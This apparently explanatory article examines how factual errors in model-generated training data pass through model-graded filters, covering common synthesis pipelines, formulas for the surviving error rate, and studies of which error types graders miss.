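# Factual errors that survive model-graded filtering of synthetic training data

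## How models write and filter their own training data

Synthetic data is training text written by a model rather than collected from people. Developers of large language models use it in pre-training, the long first pass over trillions of words, and in post-training, the shorter rounds that teach a model to answer questions, write code and use tools. Because models make mistakes, developers often have a model read the new text before training and use a rule to choose what to keep. Some false statements get through this filter, and the next model learns from them.

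In an invented example, settlers founded the town of Ashby Falls in 1847. A developer gives a model, the generator, a web page on the region's history and asks for a list of questions and answers. One answer swaps two digits and gives the founding date as 1874. A second model, the grader, scores the list from 0 to 5 for clarity and usefulness, and gives it a 4 because it is clear and useful. The filter is the rule that decides what to keep based on these scores, and here it keeps everything that scores 4 or more. The wrong date therefore enters the next model's training set, perhaps in several wordings if the developer asked for several rewrites of the page. That model may later give the date to a user or write it into new training text, which starts the cycle again. Each cycle of producing data, filtering it and training the next model on it is a generation.

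No person or program in that chain looked the date up. The wrong date is a factual error, meaning a false claim about the world, however well the answer reads. It is also an unfaithful claim, meaning one that the source document given to the generator does not support. The two often occur together, but not always. If the web page had the wrong date and the generator copied it, the answer would be faithful but false. If the generator silently corrected the page's error, the answer would be true but unfaithful, and a grader that compared the two texts would have good reason to reject it. Style faults (padding, a stilted tone) and format faults (a missing answer, a table where the prompt asked for a list) are separate problems and usually easier to spot, because the prompt and the answer contain all the evidence needed.

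The errors a filter can catch depend on what it compares each item with. Reference answers, source documents, program runs and human experts are all outside checks, because the result does not depend on the model being trained. Without an outside check, the grader can use only what it learned in its own training. When the grader is also the model being trained, this is called self-grading. Four pipelines produce much of the synthetic text in use, and they differ considerably in what they check items against.

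### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling suits problems that have a known answer.

1. The developer collects problems together with their reference answers.
2. A model makes several attempts at each problem, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
3. A program or a grader compares the final answer of each attempt with the reference.
4. The filter keeps the attempts that match and discards the others.
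5. A model trains on what remains.

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this process. For a problem x, a teacher model T produces K attempts y₁, …, y_K, and the training set includes only those with corr(y) = 1, where corr tests the final answer. In the paper's experiments, K was 16, and problems that no attempt solved dropped out of the training set.

The test checks only the final answer. If a question asks when a town was founded and the reference answer is "1847", the test would reject a response that gives another year, but it would pass one that gives the right year and makes a false claim about the town's mill halfway through the explanation. It would also pass a response that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts at a question create more chances for this to happen.

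Some developers therefore check the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), from Tencent, describes a model for robots and other physical agents that learned partly from its own filtered reasoning. The team sampled four attempts per question and required the final answer to reach a set score against the reference. A critic model then graded the reasoning for coherence, repetition and whether its steps were based on the image. The team also favored questions on which the surviving attempts agreed. About a million examples remained. Of these tests, only the comparison with the reference is an outside check. Agreement between attempts is a reasonable sign of reliability only when the model's mistakes vary, because attempts that repeat the same mistake also agree.

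Code allows a stricter filter, because a program that does not compile can be rejected without a grader's opinion. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers report building a collection of CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, by compiling each candidate, testing its numerical output, timing it, and keeping the fastest of the correct ones.

### Self-Instruct

In Self-Instruct, a method that dates from 2022, the model supplies the questions too.

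1. People write a small pool of example tasks, the seeds.
2. The model reads a handful of them and invents new tasks in the same vein.
3. The model answers the tasks it has invented.
4. The filter drops tasks that closely resemble earlier ones, along with items that have obvious defects of form.
5. The remaining tasks join the pool, and tasks and answers together become training data.

These questions have no reference answers because nobody knew them in advance. The original filter looked mainly at overlap in wording and simple features such as length, and a manual check of the data found many wrong answers.

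*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a similar method. NVIDIA used the training portions of many public question sets as seeds and had models write new questions and answers on subjects including science, factual knowledge, logic and code. The team then checked the items for correct formatting and missing fields, removed duplicates, and applied further filters that varied by task. Suppose a new item asks when settlers founded Ashby Falls, offers four dates and wrongly marks 1874 as correct. If the item is properly formatted, complete and not a duplicate, only a task-specific filter could catch the error, and only if that filter had something to compare the date with.

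### Distillation

Distillation moves the skill of one model, the teacher, into another, the student.

1. The developer collects prompts.
2. The teacher, usually the larger or more specialized model, answers them, often with its reasoning written out.
3. A filter removes some of the answers.
4. The student trains to reproduce the others.

The third step varies more here than in any other pipeline. *OneSearch-VL* (2026), which covers an agent that researches questions about images and video, describes a fairly strict version. The teacher, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, attempted each task with real search tools and without seeing the reference answer. GPT-4o then compared the teacher's final response with the reference, allowing for different wording. A second check of the process required at least one useful tool call, consistency with what the tools had returned, and no needless repetition. The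 student was trained only on runs that passed both checks.

Ordinary conversation has no reference to withhold. For its chat data, NVIDIA first generated several replies to each prompt with GLM-5, another developer's model. A reward model, which scores replies for quality, then picked the best one. This filter only chooses among the replies in a batch, so if they all give 1874, it still keeps one of them.

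A newer variant, on-policy distillation, has no accept-or-reject filter. The student writes the text and the teacher rates it word by word. For each word, the student receives a signal of roughly log π_T − log π_S, where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to that word at that point. The signal is positive when the teacher gives the word a higher probability than the student does. DeepSeek replaced a whole stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) with this procedure, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and NVIDIA used more than ten specialized teachers in the same way. If the teacher gives 1874 a high probability, training pushes the student toward 1874 too.

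### Rewriting source documents

The fourth pipeline starts from text that already exists.

1. The developer selects documents, mostly web pages.
2. A prompt asks the generator for a new form: a summary, a set of questions, a tutorial.
3. The generator rewrites each document, often several times under different prompts.
4. In some pipelines a grader compares the new text with the old.
5. The developer mixes the rewritten text with ordinary web text and trains on both.

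FinePhrase is a large open example, described by Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They used SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, to turn web pages into mathematics problems, lists of frequently asked questions, tables and tutorials. This produced 1.35 billion samples containing 486 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and took only about 14,700 hours of processor time on 100 graphics processors. The pipeline they describe has no fourth step. They tested the data by training models on it and evaluating those models on 12 benchmarks.

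One of their published samples is based on a web article about the Los Angeles architect Paul Revere Williams. Given the mathematics prompt, SmolLM2 wrote a question about who Williams was, followed by a short biography under the heading "Solution". This is a format error even if the biography is accurate, because there is nothing to calculate. Given the table prompt, SmolLM2 listed Ellen DeGeneres among Williams's notable clients. This is almost certainly a factual error, because Williams died in 1980, when DeGeneres was in her early twenties. She more likely came to own one of his houses later. The claim is also unfaithful if SmolLM2 introduced the error rather than copying it from the article.

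Other teams do compare the two texts. *DataOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that cleans pre-training text piece by piece, and includes a grader prompt that shows a passage before and after the rewrite. The rewrite must keep all substantive content. It may add reasoning steps, analogies or explanations of jargon, provided each addition is correct and follows either from the passage or from uncontroversial knowledge of the subject. Allowing additions from uncontroversial knowledge is sensible, but the grader has to rely on its own knowledge to check them.

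*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses a grader trained for the purpose to sort rewritten question-and-answer pairs into three bins: on-topic questions with correct answers, incorrect or unsupported answers, and questions that stray from the source. Because false answers and true but unsupported ones share a bin, the grader measures faithfulness, and its results alone don't show how much of the rejected text was false. The researchers also extracted the names in each source document and counted how many reappeared in the rewrite. This check guards well against omissions but would not detect two transposed digits.

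Models can also rewrite source text in another language. Openly licensed Korean text is scarce, and *KORMo* (2025), which introduces a Korean model, generated five Korean datasets from English seed material. A grader must be reliable in both languages to check such text against its source.

### What developers use and what they check

Model reports from late 2025 and 2026 show all four pipelines, or close variants of them, in routine use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, reports the largest volume, about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Problem-solving text that spells out its reasoning makes up nearly 17% of the whole corpus. The developers trained on most of the synthetic text without verifying it. They did not compare mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. They argue that pre-training needs variety above all, and that strict verification would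 throw away tokens and narrow the range. This argument has some merit, since correctness filters do remove problems that the generator cannot yet solve. But skipping verification also leaves the generator's errors in the next model's training data.

DeepSeek emphasizes post-training. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company attributes essentially all of its gains there to better synthesized tasks and practice environments, and describes the training algorithm itself as standard. For programming tasks, one group of agents builds the exercise and its tests, and other agents attempt it. A separate inspection agent then checks the results for broken environments, factual errors, tests that do not match the task description, and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes through the process again. Few of these reports list factual errors as a target. However,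 the errors here are in programming exercises, where tests can settle many disputes, and the procedure offers little guidance on checking other kinds of facts, such as the history of a town.

NVIDIA's disclosures are the most detailed, and the strength of the check falls off as the subject moves away from code:

- CUDA programs had to compile and give the right numbers.
- A language model judged the science examples for format and quality of reasoning.
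- Another language model, Qwen3-235B, evaluated the correctness of answers to questions about federal regulations.
- For translated safety examples, a program translated the text back into English and dropped whatever had drifted too far from the original; people then looked at the best and worst cases by hand.

For questions about plain facts, NVIDIA extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and gave Qwen3-30B each statement with its context, so the model did not have to recall the fact. Errors can still occur if the model misreads the statement or the article is wrong.

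*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) briefly surveys reasoning datasets and finds that their pipelines often depend on stronger teachers, answers known to be correct or external verifiers. These aids are plentiful in mathematics and code but scarce for ordinary facts, which are usually checked against a source text, where one exists, or the grader's memory. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), on a model for engineering work, the team first removes duplicate, ambiguous and insufficiently supported samples, then does a small trial training run to find where the resulting model fails. If a failure traces back to missing evidence or a wrong answer, the team corrects the data before the next round.

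Synthetic text also passes from one developer to another. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists among its training material an NVIDIA dataset generated by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. The Qwen and DeepSeek licensing terms still apply to that dataset and bind anyone who distributes a model trained on it. Any wrong date in the dataset is passed on too, but without a label to identify it.

Most of these accounts come from developers who release their models openly. Practice at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may differ.

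### Why a quality score need not measure truth

The filter in the Ashby Falls example relied on a score for clarity and usefulness, and many real filters use similar scores. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which is based on ratings by the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scores web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value; Niklaus and colleagues treated pages with a 4 or 5 as high quality. Such a classifier predicts a rating from features of the text such as its topic, its vocabulary and how it explains things. Changing 1847 to 1874 doesn't alter those features, so the score should hardly move. Rewriting may even help an error pass the filter, because a muddled page with a wrong date would score badly, while a tidy question-and-answer version with the same wrong date would score well.

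Such scores can also fail to measure what they are meant to. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that its quality classifiers gave high scores to translated advertisements and everyday chatter, which the team noticed only after training had begun. For the public release, it ran an extra filtering pass with a language model and removed about a tenth of the tokens. DeepSeek uses a different standard and drops text from weaker models because it adds little information to the corpus. A false date could easily pass that test because it would be new to the corpus.

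In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared two filters by planting faulty items in a body of synthetic text. One filter used a reward model's score, and the other checked for hallucinations, or invented content. The two filters rejected largely different items, and the researchers concluded that a pipeline needs both. The overlap might be larger or smaller for faults that occur naturally, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high reward score implies a true text.

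Developers can judge a dataset by the model it produces instead of scoring the texts, but this can favor a generator that makes more mistakes. Adding NVIDIA's fact questions late in training raised a smaller model's score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, from 40.24 to 50.16. In the FinePhrase experiments, however, better scores did not always come from more accurate data. Niklaus and colleagues compared six generators of similar size and audited 10,000 of each one's mathematics outputs. SmolLM2 made the most arithmetic mistakes, but the student models trained on its text had the best average benchmark scores. Qwen 3 was the most accurate at arithmetic and had the weakest students. The other four showed no clear pattern. The researchers attributed this to variety in the text. Of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs, 7,619 opened with the same ten characters.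 These results don't show that the mistakes are harmless. The main comparison used students of 1.2 billion parameters and benchmarks of general knowledge, reading and reasoning, none of which would have detected an error such as a wrong founding date for a small town.

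## How many errors a filter leaves behind

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 short answers about the history of small towns, and 200 of them are wrong. This time the grader does check facts. It accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so the training set gains 760 right answers and 80 wrong ones. The filter removes 120 of the 200 wrong answers and only 40 right ones, but 9.5% of the 840 accepted answers are still wrong.

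### The surviving error rate

Three quantities produce that result: p, the share of generated items that are wrong (20% here); φ, the chance that the grader accepts a right item (95%); and ψ, the chance that it accepts a wrong one (40%). Wrong items that pass make up pψ of everything generated, and right items that pass make up (1 − p)φ. The surviving error rate, meaning the share of accepted items that are wrong, is therefore

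pψ / (pψ + (1 − p)φ) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.76) ≈ 9.5%.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before filtering, the odds of an error are p/(1 − p), or 1 to 4 in the example, and the filter multiplies them by ψ/φ, or 0.42. If a grader accepts right and wrong items equally often, the ratio is 1 and filtering only shrinks the dataset. If it accepts wrong items more often, as a grader that is biased toward the false version of a fact would, filtering raises the error rate.

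In this example, the surviving error rate depends much more on ψ, the share of incorrect examples the filter keeps, than on φ, the share of correct examples it keeps. Halving ψ to 20% would cut the surviving error rate from 9.5% to 5%, while raising φ to 100% would cut it only to 9.1%.

Developers can easily obtain a grader's overall accuracy and a filter's acceptance rate, but neither is enough to determine how many errors remain. The grader in the example gives the correct verdict on 880 of the 1,000 answers. A grader that rejected every wrong answer and accepted 85% of the right ones would also be correct 880 times, but it would leave no errors. Similarly, the example filter keeps 84% of its items, and so would a perfect grader if the generator were wrong 16% of the time.

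Most published values of φ and ψ come from mathematics, where answers are easy to mark. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, collects many of them. On a set of competition problems, one language-model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In a test where the wrong answers were artificial corruptions, a stricter grader, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If 20% of the items were wrong before filtering, 9.1% of the items the first grader accepted would be wrong, compared with 0.8% for the stricter grader. The first grader would keep about 740 of every 1,000 items, and the stricter one about 490.

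### Why φ and ψ are not fixed

Graders judge ordinary facts poorly when they have nothing to compare a claim with. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three language-model judges the same text with and without its source. They measured each judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of φ and 1 − ψ and is 0.5 for random guessing. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Every judge did better with the source than any judge did without it, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

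Balanced accuracy does not determine φ and ψ separately, but if a judge erred equally often in both directions, filtering would reduce an initial error rate of 20% to about 15–16% without the source and to 6–7% with it. A developer who rewrites web pages can give the judge the original page. Self-Instruct has no such page, so 15–16% is probably closer to what a filter can achieve there, at least with judges of this quality.

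The share of wrong answers that a grader accepts, ψ, also depends on the model that generated them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers without reference solutions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The trend also held for college-level knowledge questions. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface mistakes, whereas a strong model's wrong answer tends to be coherent throughout.

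Better generators therefore improve filtered data less than they improve unfiltered data. If a weak generator is wrong 40% of the time, a strong one is wrong 20% of the time, and they have those two values of ψ, then with φ at 95% for both, the surviving error rate is about 18% in each case. Zhou and colleagues found a similar convergence. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than the smaller Gemma2-9B, but the gap was 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both sets of answers.

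Values measured on a benchmark may also fail to hold for real data. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, the same judge scored 0.939 on false statements the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on errors from a physician-curated set. The best configurations caught only 24.6% to 36.9% of planted omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% to 6.2% of sound notes. On real notes from software vendors, detection and false alarms both rose steeply. A developer who puts φ and ψ from a published test into the formula may get a result that is much too high or much too low.

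### One error in a long document

The town-history answers contained one claim each. Much synthetic text comes in longer pieces, such as tutorials and encyclopedia-style articles, and the grader often gives each piece a single verdict. If every claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, a document with 20 claims has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰). The figure may be higher for long text, since *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that the share of correct claims declines as responses lengthen, mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows well.

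An error in a long document is also harder to catch. Suppose a grader effectively checks only five of a document's 20 claims and spots 60% of the false ones it checks. It then has a 15% chance of catching a single error (5/20 × 60%), so the document passes 85% of the time. The same false claim on its own would pass 40% of the time. If a third of the documents contain one error and the grader accepts 95% of the clean ones, 31% of the accepted documents still contain an error, compared with 33% before filtering.

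The grader could check all 20 claims and reject the document at the first objection. With the original values of φ and ψ, a document with one error would then pass only 15% of the time (0.40 × 0.95¹⁹). But each true claim carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, so a document with no errors would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The ratio between these pass rates is 0.42, the same as for single claims, so the filter would be no more selective but would discard nearly two thirds of the clean documents. Few developers would accept that loss. It makes more sense to remove only the doubtful claims, if the text still reads properly without them.

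It is a simplification to assume that graders check only part of a long text, but they do perform worse as texts get longer. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in financial documents, most of them Chinese, and asked models to find them. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, fell from 40.16% to 16.66% as documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,200 words. The models were fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3, and they had to identify the sentence and the type of error, which is more than a filter needs. Current models would surely score higher, but the effect of length may well remain.

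*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) attributes the problem to dilution, which happens when the correct text around an isolated false claim hides it. Its method copies each claim out word for word and compares it with the source separately. This seems to help slightly with false claims. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared claim-by-claim judging with a single overall judgment. On common misconceptions, claim-by-claim judging was more accurate for all four judges, by one to six percentage points. On answers that were merely incomplete, it was 14.5 to 33 points less accurate in one dataset, because a list of an answer's claims doesn't include what the answer leaves out. The answers Zhang tested were short, so the advantage could be larger in long documents, where more correct text can surround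 a false claim.

### The breakdown point

How many surviving errors can a model tolerate in its training data? Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, gave an early mathematical answer for a simple case. Each training example is a point in space that belongs to one of two classes. A generator supplies the class labels and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier, their word for the grader, accepts right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, and a simple classifier trains on whatever passes. Feng and colleagues define the breakdown point as

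p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

If p is below p*, the trained classifier matches the best possible classifier on every test point. If p is above p*, it gets every point wrong, because it has learned to swap the two labels.

At the breakdown point, exactly half of the survivors are wrong. Wrong and right survivors are equally numerous when pψ = (1 − p)φ, which gives p = φ/(φ + ψ), another form of p*. This is 50% with no filter, since ψ equals φ, and rises to 100% with a perfect filter, where ψ is zero. For the town-history grader, p* is about 70%, so under the theorem's conditions a generator could be wrong more than two thirds of the time and the next model would still learn perfectly.

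Those conditions are strong:

- The verifier's decision on one example is independent of its decisions on the others.
- There are only two labels, so every wrong label points to the same alternative.
- The supply of data is unlimited.

With unlimited examples and only two possible labels, a classifier learns the right answers if correct labels outnumber wrong ones. But correct founding dates for other towns don't correct a mistake about Ashby Falls. Its founding date might appear in the training data only once, or in five rewrites of the same page that all repeat the same mistake. A surviving error rate of 9.5% is far below the theorem's limit of 50%, but the model could still learn a false date for nearly one town in ten.

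The sudden collapse that Feng and colleagues found also depends on assuming unlimited data. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, extends the analysis to a mix of real and filtered synthetic data, and finds a smooth decline instead. In reinforcement learning, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a related boundary that does not involve p. Accuracy rises if the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and falls if it accepts wrong answers more often.

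Feng and colleagues tested their idea on a task with more than two possible answers. They trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, five numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. For each matrix, the model produced 50 candidate answers, and an answer counted as right if its relative error was within a set tolerance. At a tolerance of 1%, the best of the 50, chosen by comparison with the true eigenvalues, was right 60.4% of the time. The candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than when the model produced a single answer (20.2%). The model often produced a right answer that it could not pick out using its own probabilities.

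They then trained new models on the generator's output, using verifiers that accepted every right answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. Without filtering, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original training set, produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. New models began to beat the generator when p* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts about 54% of wrong answers. Feng and colleagues describe this value as close to the generator's error rate, but if the generator was right only about 20% of the time, roughly two thirds of the accepted answers were still wrong. The half-and-half rule therefore doesn't transfer exactly to this task. One likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one another and can be close to the right answer, while in the theorem every wrong label is the same. Across the verifiers,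 though, a higher p* went with better models.

In the last experiment, a fine-tuned Llama-2 wrote news summaries, then it and a fine-tuned Llama-3 each selected which ones to keep. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was worse at selecting them. Training on Llama-3's selection produced a model about as good as training on a random selection did, while training on Llama-2's own selection produced a model better than the original generator.

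Each model kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity, meaning those that were most probable as text under that model. Neither checked whether a summary was true, so this result does not support self-grading of facts. The researchers scored the results by how many words they shared with human summaries. They suggest that Llama-2 selected examples that were easy to learn from, and note that its selection drew on many more articles than the generator's original training set had contained. The lesson for factual filtering is that a model's skill at a task is a poor substitute for measuring its φ and ψ on the text it will filter.

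### What strictness costs

Many graders produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers both ψ and φ, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how fast each falls. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, measured both effects in a system they call CausalSynth. The system first draws a structured record, such as an imaginary patient's vital signs and diagnoses, from a causal model. A language model then writes the record up as free text, and a verifier compares the text with the record. If they disagree, the language model gets a note on what was wrong and tries again, up to ten times.

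For descriptions that need interpretation, the verifier estimates how likely it is that the text implies each item in the record. Cheng and colleagues varied the score needed to pass, using Llama-3.1-70B as the writer and people to judge 500 samples:

| Threshold | Accepted samples with an error the verifier missed | Recall (valid text accepted) | Accuracy of the accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8.2% | 99.2% | 91.3% |
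| 0.80 | 4.1% | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| 0.85 | 1.8% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.90 | 1.1% | 90.1% | 98.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.8% | 78.2% | 94.3% |

The increase from 0.70 to 0.85 reduces missed errors by 6.4 percentage points and recall (φ) by 2.9 points. The increase from 0.85 to 0.95 reduces missed errors by only one more point but lowers recall by 18. The accepted set also matches the records less accurately at 0.95 than at 0.85. Cheng and colleagues explain that an overly strict verifier rejects valid text and forces the language model to rewrite it, which introduces new departures from the record.

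These errors are mismatches with a record, so the figures measure faithfulness to that record. The figures apply best to pipelines that rewrite source documents, where the grader can likewise compare the output with its source. They are of little use for setting a threshold when the grader relies on memory.

Strict filtering can also hurt when the grader makes no mistakes. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, with a verifier that measures the exact error of every generated answer. Tightening the threshold first lowered the retrained model's error, then raised it because too few examples were left. This happened when retraining updated only some of the model's parameters, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why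 Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended Feng and colleagues' two-label setting to limited data and to filters that also select by difficulty. In their simulations, keeping only a small set of hard examples worked best when the generator was strong and data was plentiful, but keeping everything was better when the generator was weak or data was scarce. These results come from simple models, but they lend some support to the K2-Horizon developers' worry that strict verification wastes useful text.

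A strict filter is more likely to remove correct answers to hard questions than correct answers to easy ones. Zhou and colleagues found that φ falls on hard problems. Graders often work out their own solution for comparison, and they may reject a correct answer when that solution is wrong.

CausalSynth shows that coverage loss can begin with the generator. Cheng and colleagues divided their patient-monitoring records, all of them valid, into typical and atypical ones according to how probable each was under the causal model. At the first attempt, Llama-3.1-70B produced text that matched the record for 82% of typical cases and only 18% of atypical ones. The model tends to replace an unusual combination with a familiar one. Given a person with a high income and low spending, it may write that the person spends freely. The verifier should reject such text, but if the pipeline then drops the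 record, the data loses the unusual case. If one record in ten were atypical, these rates would reduce the atypical share of the accepted set to about 2.4%.

Retrying with feedback recovers much of the loss. After ten attempts, Llama-3.1-70B had succeeded on 99% of typical records and 88% of atypical ones. The smaller Llama-3-8B had succeeded on 89% of typical records and 58% of atypical ones. CausalSynth logs every record it fails to write up, so a developer can see what is missing and give the surviving atypical records more weight in training.

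## Which kinds of factual error graders miss

The acceptance rate for wrong items, ψ, averages over very different kinds of error. The town-history grader accepted 80 of 200 wrong answers. Suppose 100 of those answers contained an impossible date, such as February 30, and the grader accepted 5 of them, while the other 100 contained a plausible but wrong year and it accepted 75. Plausible wrong years would then make up half of the errors before filtering and 94% after it.

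Factual errors that graders miss can be grouped by the evidence that would expose them. A grader may lack a fact it never learned, the page the generator worked from, or a record newer than its training data. A reference answer, a source document or a search can sometimes supply the missing evidence, but none of them exposes every type of error. Misconceptions that the generator and the grader share can take any of the forms below.

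### Obscure facts

Suppose the generator writes that the Ashby Falls mill employed 340 people in 1911, when the true number was 210. A grader that has not seen either number can only judge whether 340 sounds reasonable for a mill. It could catch the error with a reference answer, if the question asked for the number, or with a source document that gave it. A search would help only if someone had put the mill's records online.

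Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, tested how well a model can judge such facts from memory. They generated claims from the statistical tables of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. A typical claim gave one country's value for a measure in a given year, and the false versions multiplied that value by a factor such as 0.5 or 2. Qwen3-30B-A3B then judged whether each claim was true or false without seeing the data. It labeled 6,838 of 7,834 true claims false and 614 of 6,809 false claims true.

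That gives a φ of 12.7% and a ψ of 9.0%. If 20% of the items were wrong before filtering, a filter with those values would discard 88% of the data and still leave an error rate of about 15% in the rest. The model had almost no basis for judging the claims, since it gave the exact value only 2% of the time when the researchers hid the number in a claim and asked for it.

Graders can also be too generous. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 graders rated replies to 5,000 prompts, one reply at a time and without a reference. Their scores bunched near the top of the scale and changed from run to run. Graders probably err in different directions because the tasks differ, since a bare statistic looks doubtful and a well-written reply looks good. Developers can learn little from either kind of verdict about whether an obscure claim is true.

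Without a reference answer, graders tend to agree with human experts only on questions the graders could have answered themselves. One workaround is to have the grader answer first and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that this improves grading when the grader's answer is right and worsens it when that answer is wrong, because the grader then marks down correct answers. The method therefore helps least with obscure facts. The same paper reports that models are better at recognizing right answers (φ) than wrong ones (ψ), though ψ usually matters more in a filter.

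### Small changes in fluent text

Swapping 1847 for 1874 leaves a sentence that reads as well as before. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on such changes in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*. They replaced names, dates, numbers and units in Japanese articles from the newspaper publisher Nikkei, then asked the model to mark the wrong words without using search. It found 38.8% of them, and 78.7% of its marks were correct, for an F1 score of 52%. On 147 mistakes that the newspaper had printed and later corrected, F1 was only 16.9%. Those mistakes were probably harder to find, since human editors had already missed them.

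The researchers repeated the test on articles from Wikinews, an open news site, and broke down the results by type of error. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 70% on numbers with the wrong order of magnitude and 57% on wrong units or periods. It reached 44% on wrong names, 37% on wrong figures that had the right number of digits, and 34% on wrong dates. Anyone with a rough sense of company prices can see that SoftBank did not buy the chip designer Arm for 300 million yen (the price was about 3 trillion), but a reader has to know the year to see that Apple did not unveil the first iPhone in 2004.

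Models seldom make the mistakes that are easiest to catch. Iwamoto and colleagues also sorted 620 false answers from two benchmarks of model errors. Only one answer contained a wrong magnitude, a wrong unit or a common Japanese spelling error. Most of the wrong figures had the right number of digits, and many of the wrong names were of the right type, such as one former Japanese prime minister in place of another. These proportions are rough because one benchmark contains errors that its makers induced on purpose. Still, a developer who measures ψ with an even mix of planted errors will probably underestimate it for generated text.

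FinED-Bench, the financial benchmark that He and colleagues built, gives detection rates for more types. It contains 973 documents with 4,123 planted errors of 15 types. The table shows the share that two models found for eight of the types:

| Planted error | Example | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible date | April 31 | 91% | 71% |
| Wrong unit | A project planned for 180 hours instead of 180 days | 90% | 62% |
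| Conflicting dates | Bids open the day before the deadline for submitting them | 80% | 33% |
| Conflicting numbers | A tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another | 60% | 23% |
| Missing element | A coke price without the usual weekly change | 49% | 19% |
| Wrong law cited | A definition of medical insurance that cites rules on government investment | 27% | 29% |
| Wrong calculation | Parts that do not add up to the total | 22% | 13% |
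| Ambiguous wording | A ban with an undefined exception for "special circumstances" | 0% | 2% |

GPT-4o's rates were higher, but only 38% of what it flagged was a planted error with the correct label. GPT-4o also wrote and screened the planted errors before human experts checked them, which may inflate its results. Two finance students who read 100 of the documents also missed many errors, finding 61% of the general ones and about 45% of those that required financial knowledge or reasoning, though over 80% of what they flagged was right.

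Most of these errors can be detected from the document alone. Both models missed more than three quarters of the wrong totals, even though catching them requires no outside knowledge. A program would check totals better than a grader, because a model can write out the sum that a passage implies and the program can calculate it. A changed founding date doesn't contradict anything else in the document. Comparing the document with its source would reveal the error directly. A reference answer would reveal it only if the question asked for that date, and a search would do so only if it found a page with the correct date.

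### Sources that are wrong or out of date

A grader that only compares a text with its source cannot catch a wrong date that the generator copied from that source. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested whether models pass on false input as faithfully as true input. They turned facts of local interest from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia into short records and made false versions by swapping in other people, places or dates. Nine open-weight models wrote the records up as sentences, and another model, Kimi K3, scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its record. The average was 4.49 for true records and 4.44 for false ones, so the generators reproduced false input almost as reliably as true input.

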